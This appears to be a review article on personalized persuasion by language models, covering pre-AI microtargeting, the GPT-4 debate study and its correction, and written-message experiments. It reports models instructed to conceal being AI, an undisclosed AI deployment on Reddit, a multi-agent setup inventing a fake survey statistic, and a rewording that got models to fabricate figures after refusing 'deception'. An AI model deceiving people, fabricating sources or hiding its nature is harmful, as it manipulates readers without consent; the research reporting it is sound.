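# Personalized AI persuasion: controlled experiments and the r/ChangeMyView field study

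## What personalized persuasion is and how experiments measure it

Personalized persuasion means fitting a persuasive message to the person who will read it. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes replies to prompts. Given a few facts about a reader, such as age, party or personality, it can tailor an argument to that individual. Since 2023 researchers have run experiments to test whether such facts make the models more persuasive. Most of these took place in online surveys, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran one with undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

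Much of the confusion about this research comes from treating three questions as one: how persuasive the models are, how much more persuasive personal data makes them, and how easily someone can use a general-purpose model to target one person. A model may be very persuasive even if personal data doesn't make it more so.

### How a model personalizes a message

A model can personalize its output without retraining if the prompt includes facts about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, printed the prompts they gave to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A standing instruction told the model to act as a political persuasion expert and to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader, without mentioning the reader's details or admitting to being an AI. The prompt listed between one and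 nine facts about "Person X" and asked for about 200 words to persuade Person X of a given position. A web application filled in these details while each participant was still taking the survey. Other participants got a generic message, which the same model wrote for the same purpose without any facts about the reader.

The facts about a person used to tailor a message, called personal attributes, are of several kinds. Hackenburg and Margetts used seven demographic attributes (age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation and location) and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement), partly because real voter databases hold this kind of information. Other researchers use personality, usually the five broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Another kind is prior opinion, meaning what the person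 already thinks about the issue in dispute. The model can use it to identify the objection it has to answer, which it could only guess at from age or occupation.

People can report all of these in a questionnaire, or someone can infer them from what they do and write online. Researchers have predicted personality from blogs, tweets and Facebook profiles. According to work cited in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023), an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook Likes can judge that person's personality more accurately than their spouse can. Inference removes the need for a questionnaire but adds a source of error, because the model tailors its argument to a guess that can be wrong. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that an LLM can also pick up cues from the reader's writing style, or ask questions and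 use the answers.

### Targeting before language models

Researchers were testing personalized persuasion well before they used AI to do it. For *Personalized Persuasion* (2012), Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, each aimed at a different one of the Big Five personality traits, and showed them to 324 people. The version for extraverts promised that "you'll always be where the excitement is". The version for anxious readers, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science in *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, began "Stay safe and secure". People gave higher ratings to advertisements that better fitted their own personality. The researchers collected only these ratings, and people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it.

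Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, measured behavior in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They could not give millions of users a personality test, so they inferred personality from a single Like, counting a user who liked "Stargate" as an introvert and one who liked "Making People Laugh" as an extravert. In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, women who saw an advertisement matched to their inferred personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research on matching and concluded that it usually helps but sometimes backfires.

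Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made targeting notorious. A Facebook quiz app built by the academic Aleksandr Kogan had about 300,000 users, but it also collected data on their friends, and Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan modelled personality traits from quiz answers and Facebook Likes. His company sold Cambridge Analytica data on some 30 million American voters, which the firm matched to its own voter files. In a 2019 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the firm used the matched personality scores to profile voters and target advertising. The FTC later found that the firm had obtained the data by deception.

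The company's methods were less impressive than the publicity suggested. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (2020), which examined the company's servers and email, reported to Parliament that it had mostly used standard methods and freely available software. The predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build the models, and some of the company's own staff doubted them. The ICO could not establish whether Kogan's data was used in any particular part of a campaign, and found that the company had no role in Britain's EU referendum beyond some initial enquiries. Both regulators were investigating how data was handled and did not set out to measure whether advertisements had changed votes.

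Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2022, which MIT News reported under the headline *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Microtargeting means sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals according to their attributes. The researchers showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, and recorded which advertisements persuaded which people. They then showed some of over 5,000 new participants the advertisement that had done best overall, and others the one a statistical model picked for someone like them. Choosing the advertisement by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the one that did best overall. Using up to four attributes added no benefit beyond that. The gain varied considerably between the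 two policies and was smaller in a second experiment based on a less common campaign situation.

This is about as fair a test of targeting as one could devise, because it compared targeting with the best available message rather than an average one. But the targeting still consisted of choosing among finished advertisements, all of which someone had to make and then test on thousands of people. LLMs remove the need for a stock of finished messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public between January 2022 and October 2025, describes a shift from selecting human-written content to generating tailored text automatically. A campaign can now produce a different text for each of a million voters from a prompt template and a table of attributes.

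Campaigns also have to pay to reach voters, so LLMs cut the total cost of persuasion by much less than they cut the cost of writing. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that LLM persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

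### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose an experimenter wants to raise support for a new road toll and measures it on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter divides people at random into four groups, and the averages afterwards look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the group read | Average support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| A message by a human writer | 54 |
| A message by an AI with no facts about the reader | 56 |
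| A message by the same AI with facts about the reader | 57 |

Comparing the AI's message with no message shows how persuasive the AI is. Its effect is 6 points without personal data and 7 with it. Comparing the AI with the human writer shows whether it is better than a person at the same job. It leads by 2 points without the data and 3 with it. The personalization effect is the 1-point difference between the AI with the data and the same AI without it.

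These numbers are all correct, but any of them can be mistaken for the effect of personalization. The personalized AI shifts opinion by 7 points, 6 of which it would achieve without personal data. Its effect is 75% larger than that of human writers (7 points against 4), but two thirds of that lead would remain without the data. An experiment that compares only the personalized AI with humans cannot separate the effect of personalization from the effect of using AI. The most quoted figure in this field, the 81.7% higher odds of agreement in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), comes from such a comparison, between GPT-4 with access to personal data and human debaters.

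*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, though results varied widely from study to study. Only one of its twelve estimates involved personalization, so the average doesn't show whether personal data makes AI more or less persuasive.

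The choice of baseline matters even among studies of targeting. In their beauty campaign, Matz and colleagues compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. If a mismatched advertisement puts people off, that comparison will show a larger effect than one with a decent generic advertisement, which is what an advertiser would otherwise run. Hackenburg and Margetts used both baselines. One group read generic messages, and another read messages that GPT-4 had tailored to attributes the readers did not have. The comparison with mismatched messages shows whether the personal information has to be accurate, but only the comparison with generic messages shows whether using it is better than using none.

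A model without personal data knows nothing about the reader when it writes a static message, but in a chat it sees everything the person types, including their objections, and can respond. An experiment with conversations therefore measures how much the personal data adds beyond that, which could well be less than it adds to a static message.

### Units and uncertainty

In a study with random assignment, chance decides who gets which message. Nothing else should differ systematically between the groups, so the experimenter can attribute the difference between them to the message. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it hard to go looking for a favorable result afterwards and makes changes of plan visible. For example, Hackenburg and Margetts disclosed that they had added three background variables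 to their planned analysis.

Researchers report effects in several units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 56% is 6 percentage points. The same rise is also a 12% increase, which sounds larger. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different scales. If answers in the toll experiment had a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's 6-point effect would be 0.24 standard deviations and the 1-point personalization effect would be 0.04.

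Odds ratios cause the most confusion. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If 50% of one group agree and 60% of the other do, the odds are 1 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A headline writer may report that as "50% more likely to agree", although the share who agree is only a fifth higher. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost equal to the ratio of probabilities, but the absolute numbers can be tiny. In the beauty campaign, the odds ratio for purchases was 1.54, but only about 15 women in every 100,000 bought something after a matched advertisement, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one.

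A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. For those purchases, it ran from 1.25 to 1.90. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is statistically significant because the interval excludes 1. For clicks, the interval ran from 0.96 to 1.04, so any effect was probably small. A wide interval that includes 1 is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

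That last situation comes up often with personalization because small effects take many more participants to detect. With the spread assumed above, and opinion measured once, an experimenter needs roughly 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, and about 9,800 per group for a 1-point effect. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 participants in total. So a study can be large enough to show clearly that an AI persuades but too small to show whether personal data helped.

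How an experiment measures persuasion also matters. Some experiments ask people how persuasive they found a message, others measure their opinions afterwards, and a few record behavior such as purchases. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message may overstate its effect, and when a study had more than one measure, they preferred the one closest to actual change.

### Persuasion and manipulation

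None of these measures shows whether a person was convinced by a good argument or tricked. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" broadly, for influence that works through someone's decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. They distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They define deception as manipulation by means of false beliefs. Other writers exclude manipulation from persuasion. Simon, for example, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that scrutiny by deceiving them.

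The line between persuasion and manipulation is disputed, whichever terms one uses. Jones and Bergen think there may often be "no bright line", and give the selective use of true facts as an example. Personalization is hard to classify because readers can inspect a tailored argument as well as any other, but cannot see why they were shown that one. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it arguably manipulative to match messages to people's personalities without their awareness. Yet people adjust what they say to their listener all the time, and few would object to a doctor who does so. Matz and colleagues thought the purpose mattered, since the same method could bring self-help material to people with early signs of depression, or casino advertisements to people prone to gambling.

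Concealment is easier to define than manipulation. Persuasion is covert when the person does not know that the other party is an AI, or does not know that it is trying to change their view. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide that it was an AI and that it was tailoring its messages, because real campaigns try to stay hidden and people think less of a message once they notice either. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards.

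## Debating GPT-4 when it knows who you are

The best-known experiment on personalized AI persuasion put people into short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent had a few facts about the participant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported that GPT-4 with these facts was clearly more persuasive than a human without them. Their first version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, came out in March 2024 with 820 participants instead of the final 900, and the headline figure for GPT-4 with the facts against a human without them barely changed, from 81.7% to 81.2%. The experiment also allows a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts, which the researchers initially got wrong and corrected in September 2026.

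### How the debates worked

Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited 900 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person debated once and earned about $3. Before the debate, participants filled out a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned an opponent, a topic and a side to each person who had finished the survey.

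The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 3 design. It varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had the participant's survey answers, and whether people's opinions on the topic were weak, medium or strong. The researchers ran 50 debates for each of the twelve combinations. The 600 debates involved 900 people because half were between two humans.

Before learning which side they would argue, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers then told them the answer.

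In the personalized debates between humans, one player could see the other's survey answers. When GPT-4 debated, the software put its opponent's answers in the prompt as a short list, with "(important!)" next to political orientation. The researchers told the model to use this information "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing, and never to mention it. With or without the data, GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to one or two sentences. The researchers used gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023.

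The 30 topics were American political and social questions that people could debate without doing research, such as whether to keep the penny and whether to make public college free. The researchers started with 60 topics and asked online workers to rate them. They dropped the 10 on which people agreed most, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate, and sorted the rest into three groups of ten by strength of opinion, measured as the ratings' average distance from neutral. Oddly, abortion and the death penalty were in the weak-opinion group and school uniforms in the strong one. Each topic had only 20 raters, and the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

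To measure persuasion, the researchers converted each rating so that a higher number meant more agreement with the opponent. If someone argued for the proposition and rated it 4, the converted score was 6 − 4 = 2. If they argued against it, the score stayed at 4. The statistical model then estimated how the type of opponent affected the final score, given the starting score:

log odds of finishing above *a* = baseline for *a* and the starting score + β

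Here *a* can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and β is the effect of the opponent, set to zero for a human without data. Raising *e* to the power β gives the odds ratio. This "partial proportional odds" model assumes that the opponent multiplies the odds by the same amount at all four cut-offs, but the influence of the starting score can differ between them. It suits this scale because it doesn't assume that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

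### What 81.2% means

Salvi and colleagues compared three kinds of opponent with a human who had no data:

| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Only GPT-4 with data differed significantly from the human baseline.

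The 81.2% is an increase in the odds of agreement, not the probability. Suppose that 30% of people who debated a human finished with a converted score of 4 or 5, on their opponent's side of neutral. Their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of about 0.78, or a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, which is about 44%. That is 14 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 46%. An 81.2% increase in probability would have given 54%.

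A starting probability of 50% means odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. This is the study's other famous number. Salvi and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive", which means the figure leaves out ties. It is the odds ratio in another form, not a count of debates that GPT-4 won, since nobody debated both kinds of opponent. It is also just as uncertain as the odds ratio, and the same conversion turns the confidence interval into a range of about 56% to 72%.

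*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* found only small average changes in opinion. On a five-point scale, people moved 0.22 points away from a human opponent who had no personal data about them, and 0.14 points toward GPT-4 when it had that data. The 0.36-point gap is statistically significant (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60), but more than half of it comes from people moving away from their human opponents. The researchers suspect that the format was partly responsible, because participants wrote out their own case before reading the other side and may have convinced themselves of it. GPT-4 without the data and humans with it also failed to move people toward their side on average.

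The advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was clear for topics in the weak and medium groups. In the strong group, the advantage was 64.2% and no longer significant, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. This is weak evidence that strong opinions are harder to shift, because the interval includes the overall figure of 81.2% and the grouping itself was doubtful. The first version of the paper has a more useful result. Participants' ratings changed less, in either direction, on topics that the online raters had said they knew more about.

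### Did the personal data help?

GPT-4 beat humans by a statistically significant margin with the data but not without it. This doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Without the data, GPT-4 could have been anything from somewhat worse than a human to much better, and its confidence interval overlaps a good deal with that of GPT-4 with the data. Finding out whether the two differ requires comparing them directly.

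Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it, and reported in both versions that the difference was significant, with P = 0.04. They concluded that GPT-4 with the data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. The P value was wrong because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *Author Correction* and got P = 0.07. The odds of higher agreement were 48.7% higher with the data than without it, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. (The table above gives nearly the same estimate, since 1.812 / 1.219 is about 1.49.) They now write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage, and they urge caution in crediting its lead over humans to personalization alone.

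The best estimate is still that personal data gave GPT-4 a substantial gain, larger than plain GPT-4's estimated lead over humans, and there is little practical difference between P = 0.04 and P = 0.07. It would therefore also be wrong to say that the experiment found no benefit. But the estimate is imprecise, compatible with anything from a slight loss to a more than twofold increase in the odds. Each of the two GPT-4 groups had 150 people. Judging by the width of the interval, the researchers would have needed about 350 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 48.7%, and far more to detect a small one.

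The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, but the evidence for it is borderline. On the best estimates, having the data multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.49 and human debaters' odds by 0.84, a ratio of about 1.8. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about 1.0 to 3.1 for that ratio, and 1.0 would mean no difference. The comparison was also a bit unfair to the humans, who had to read the profile and work out how to use it within the time limit.

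### How the figure gets misreported

Many later papers cite the 81.2% as if it measured what personal data adds. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) do this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, although their introduction correctly gives the baseline as a human persuader without personal data. In the methods section, they omit the word "human" and write that personalization increases the odds by 81.2% "compared to a persuader operating without personalization data". Elsewhere they call the odds a "probability", and in the discussion they write that personalization "increases persuasiveness by over 80%".

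The slip affected the design of Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment. They cited the figure as evidence that personalization is decisive, so they personalized the texts from every model they tested and had no unpersonalized AI text for comparison. They also used the 81.2% to decide how many participants they needed, although it comes from a comparison between GPT-4 and humans, and none of their participants read a human's attempt at persuasion. When their personalized GPT-4 texts did no better than a neutral text, they described this as a failure to reproduce the earlier gain from personalization, but Salvi and colleagues had never measured that gain at anything near 80%.

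Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) made the same mistake in *Tailored Truths*, writing that models were about 80% more persuasive when given their opponent's demographics. Noels and colleagues give no figure in their survey but say that access to personal information significantly improved GPT-4's success, a claim that the article originally made and the correction withdrew. Anyone citing a figure from this experiment for the effect of personal data should use 48.7%, along with its interval.

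Papers that cite the 64.4% figure tend to omit that it excludes ties, the cases in which GPT-4 and its human opponent were equally persuasive. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, without mentioning ties. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) changes the figure to "roughly two-thirds of trials", which makes it sound like a count of wins. Ties could be very common, because many people probably gave the same rating on the five-point scale before and after the debate.

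### What GPT-4 wrote, and who noticed

Salvi and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 arguments using software that counts different kinds of words. GPT-4's arguments were more analytical, relied more on facts and were harder to read. Humans wrote more, said "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences come from the prompt, which limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two and discouraged it from addressing its opponent directly.

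Neither humans nor GPT-4 wrote visibly differently when they had personal data. The researchers suspect that the data influenced which issues GPT-4 raised rather than its style. Counting words could easily miss a change in issues, because an argument about jobs and an argument about fairness can be equally analytical. But the researchers have no direct evidence for this, and GPT-4 may instead have made little use of the data.

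About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly said it was an AI, so it was evidently not very good at passing as human in this experiment. People who debated a human did no better than chance, guessing correctly 52% of the time. Participants only gave their guess at the end, so it isn't clear when those who debated GPT-4 realized it was an AI.

Recognizing the AI didn't seem to protect people. Participants who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate. This is only a correlation. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine because they don't feel they have lost to another person, or that they may have taken a well-made argument as a sign that an AI had written it. When the researchers adjusted for what people believed about their opponent, GPT-4's advantage over humans when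 it had personal data fell only slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2%.

### Limits of the experiment

Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, so human opponents might have been less convincing because many were defending a view they didn't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked this by looking only at debates in which the opponent agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with data still had an advantage, at 122.8%. However, the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%, so the check is reassuring but not very informative.

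Because sides were assigned at random, the experiment could also count people as persuaded when they had only become surer of what they already believed. For example, a supporter of free college might have had to argue against it while their opponent argued in favor. If the supporter ended the debate more strongly in favor, that counted as successful persuasion. Winning over someone who disagrees is a different task, and it is the one that most worries people about political uses of AI.

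The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants were anonymous, were paid and knew they were in an experiment. They had only a few minutes to write each argument and had to keep defending their assigned side even if they changed their minds. The researchers measured opinion changes only right after the debate, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. They call the study a proof of concept rather than a realistic estimate of how persuasive such models are on social media.

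The human debaters in Salvi and colleagues' study weren't experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters. The AI won even after the debaters had been coached, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 had to be briefer than its human opponents, so it might have done better without that limit.

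### Adding made-up statistics

Timm and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more persuasive when it can combine personal data with lies. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and let participants defend their own initial opinion, so the model argued against what each person believed unless the person was neutral. Few people have entrenched views on most of the 29 topics, which included space tourism and lab-grown meat. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after the debate.

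Each of the 33 participants had four debates with the model and read two arguments, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o-mini, all on different topics and in random order. In the "simple" debate, the researchers just told the model to change the person's mind. In the "statistics" debate, they told it to use realistic-looking figures with sources, and to invent them if necessary. In the "personalized" debate, they gave it the person's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and Big Five personality scores.

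The "mixed" debate used three copies of the model, which exchanged messages hidden from the participant before each reply. One suggested how to appeal to the participant, another used that advice to invent suitable statistics, and a third wrote the reply. In one debate about content moderation, the participant was a teacher who cared about individual expression. The second copy invented a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62% of social media users thought moderation made discussion healthier, and the third included the 62% figure in the reply.

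| What the participant got | Average shift toward the other side (7-point scale) | Share who moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 43% ± 17 |
| Statistics debate | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 44% ± 17 |
| Personalized debate | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34% ± 17 |
| Mixed debate | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51% ± 17 |
| Argument written by a human | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32% ± 16 |
| Argument written by the model | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 46% ± 17 |

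Compared with the simple debate, personalization alone lowered the average shift by 0.30 points, invented statistics alone raised it by 0.04, and the mixed debate raised it by 0.36. None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 33 participants, the margins of error were larger than the differences, and the P values for the types of debate in the main regression ranged from 0.28 to 0.98.

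Timm and colleagues emphasize that the mixed debate persuaded 51% of people, compared with 32% for the human-written argument. But the two differed in who was writing, whether it was a conversation, whether the writer had personal data, whether the statistics were false, and whether several copies of the model worked on the reply. The lead over the human text was also much smaller when measured by average shift, 1.15 points to 0.83. Personal data may well help a model choose which statistics to invent, but the mixed debate was also the only one in which the model could plan its replies in advance, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether lying helped, because no debate required the model to use genuine statistics.

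The personalized debate's poor showing could easily be due to chance, but the transcripts may help explain it. Timm and colleagues found that the model had spent much of its space expressing sympathy and repeating people's opinions back to them, which left less room for facts. The simple debate was also a demanding baseline, because in all four debates the model was given the participant's initial opinion, both as a rating and in their own words. The personalized debate therefore tested only what demographics and personality add to that information.

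The researchers found it easier than they had expected to get a model to lie. Of the several models they tried, most refused prompts containing words like "deception" or "manipulate", but most, including popular commercial ones, cooperated when asked for "data and statistics, including made-up ones if necessary". A mixed debate cost less than half a cent to run.

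## Written messages tailored to personality, demographics and politics

The disagreement over whether personal data helps a model persuade goes back largely to three papers from the first half of 2024. All three tested static messages, meaning single texts that people read and could not reply to. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tailored messages to people's psychology and concluded that it worked. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored political messages to demographic and political facts and found no average advantage over generic ones. (Sandra Matz also led the Facebook campaigns of 2017, with a different team.)

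| | Matz and colleagues | Simchon and colleagues | Hackenburg and Margetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Facts about the reader | Usually one psychological trait | Openness to experience | One to nine demographic and political attributes |
| Participants | 1,788 in seven studies | About 2,850 in four studies, two of which used AI text | 8,587 in one study |
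| Comparison | Mostly messages aimed at a different kind of person, with generic ads in one study | Ads that suited the reader's openness less well | Generic messages, wrongly tailored messages and no message |
| Outcome | Ratings of the message, and what people said they would pay | Ratings of the message | Support for the position afterwards |

### Matching messages to personality

Matz and colleagues gave GPT-3 very short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet" to reach introverts. In the first study, 120 people saw pairs of ads aimed at opposite ends of a trait, marked on an 11-point scale which they found more effective, and then took a personality test. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further toward the extravert ad. Openness (0.36) and conscientiousness (0.29) showed the same pattern, but agreeableness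 did not. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people, the three effects were smaller, between 0.16 and 0.29.

Other studies in the series covered sneakers, exercise and climate policy. In the climate study, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favor of climate action, each appealing to one moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. People divided 100 points among the speeches by how persuasive they found them. Those who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but the researchers found no such pattern for care or purity. Across the whole series, the effect went in the expected direction in 30 of 33 tests and was statistically significant in 20.

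Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies cannot show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts. They compared personalized ads with generic ones only in the last study, which involved 297 people whose personalities they knew from earlier rounds. GPT-3.5 wrote each person one ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, tailored to whichever of three traits was furthest from average in that person. The generic ads came from the same prompt without the description of the reader.

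In ratings of the first ad each person saw, the personalized version of the Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The gains for the sneakers were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was significant. Everyone eventually rated both versions, and when the researchers compared each person's two ratings, the gain for Rome shrank to 0.24 points and $58 but remained significant.

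The generic ads were a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers asked the model only for "a short ad" and didn't tell it to be persuasive. In the Rome examples they printed, the personalized ads are also longer, at about 95 to 120 words against 70 for the generic one, so people may have been responding partly to the fuller text. The model didn't always follow instructions. It ended one ad by inviting the reader to "experience the extraverted side of life", although it had been told not to mention personality traits.

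Simchon and colleagues first tested ten political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK, using a machine-learning model to score how strongly each text would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated each ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and filled in a questionnaire on their own openness. Ratings fell by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second for each standard deviation between the participant's openness and the ad's. Because the ads differed in subject as well as style, some of this effect could reflect what open-minded people like to read about.

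In the other two studies, the researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite existing ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. They kept the ten pairs from each model that their scoring model rated furthest apart, and showed each participant one version of each ad, chosen at random. This is a cleaner test because the two versions make the same case, and the effect was much smaller. Ratings fell by 0.01 points per standard deviation of distance with GPT-3, which just missed significance, and by 0.03 with ChatGPT, which was significant. All of Simchon and colleagues' comparisons were between closer and more distant matches, and none used a neutral version of the same ad, although they describe the contrast as one between "personalized" and "nonpersonalized" ads.

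The researchers argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation of 100,000 people, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, and they note that smaller margins have decided elections. But they counted a person as persuaded if that person rated the ad above the midpoint of the scale. To defend their use of ratings, they cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people consider a message and their attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained.

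Telling people about the tailoring did little to weaken its effect. In a study of 471 people, Matz and colleagues told one group that an AI had written the ads and another group that it had also aimed them at different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed the matching effect. In three later studies, pop-up warnings did not eliminate the persuasive advantage of political ads tailored to personality (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

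### Tailoring to demographics and politics

Hackenburg and Margetts collected ten attributes from every participant, but the software put only one, three, five, seven or nine of them, picked at random, into the prompt for each tailored message. Summaries of the experiment differ on how many attributes were used.

About 64% of participants read a message tailored to their real attributes, 16% a generic message, and 10% a message tailored to attributes they did not have. The remaining 10% read nothing. Each message argued for one of four political positions, and participants then answered five questions about how strongly they supported it. The table shows the rise in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

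| Subject | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

GPT-4 was clearly persuasive, except on renewable energy, which nearly everyone already supported. Correctly tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones, which did 1.4 points better on average (P = 0.226). A rough calculation from that P value gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of tailoring, from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. This result is more informative than the comparison by Salvi and colleagues, which could not distinguish no effect from a large one. If this kind of tailoring helps at all on average, it probably helps by less than a point. On China and NATO, the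 generic messages did significantly better.

Tailoring messages to more attributes did not clearly make them more persuasive. Each additional attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one. No single attribute, including party, stood out. The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than they persuaded younger people, but this could be due to chance, because the researchers also tested for differences by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion and found none.

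Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a position may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may be right about a group's average opinion but treat every member as a stereotype, which people could find off-putting. They tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected that personal data might be more useful in a conversation. Later, much larger experiments examined this possibility.

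Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found similar results in two experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. AI messages generally shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring the message to the reader worked better than using a single generic message.

### Why the results differ

The studies probably disagree in good part because they used different comparisons. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, correctly tailored messages about NATO beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points (P < 0.001), but a generic message beat both. Without the generic message, they would have reported a clear success for personalization. Most of the psychological studies did not include a generic message.

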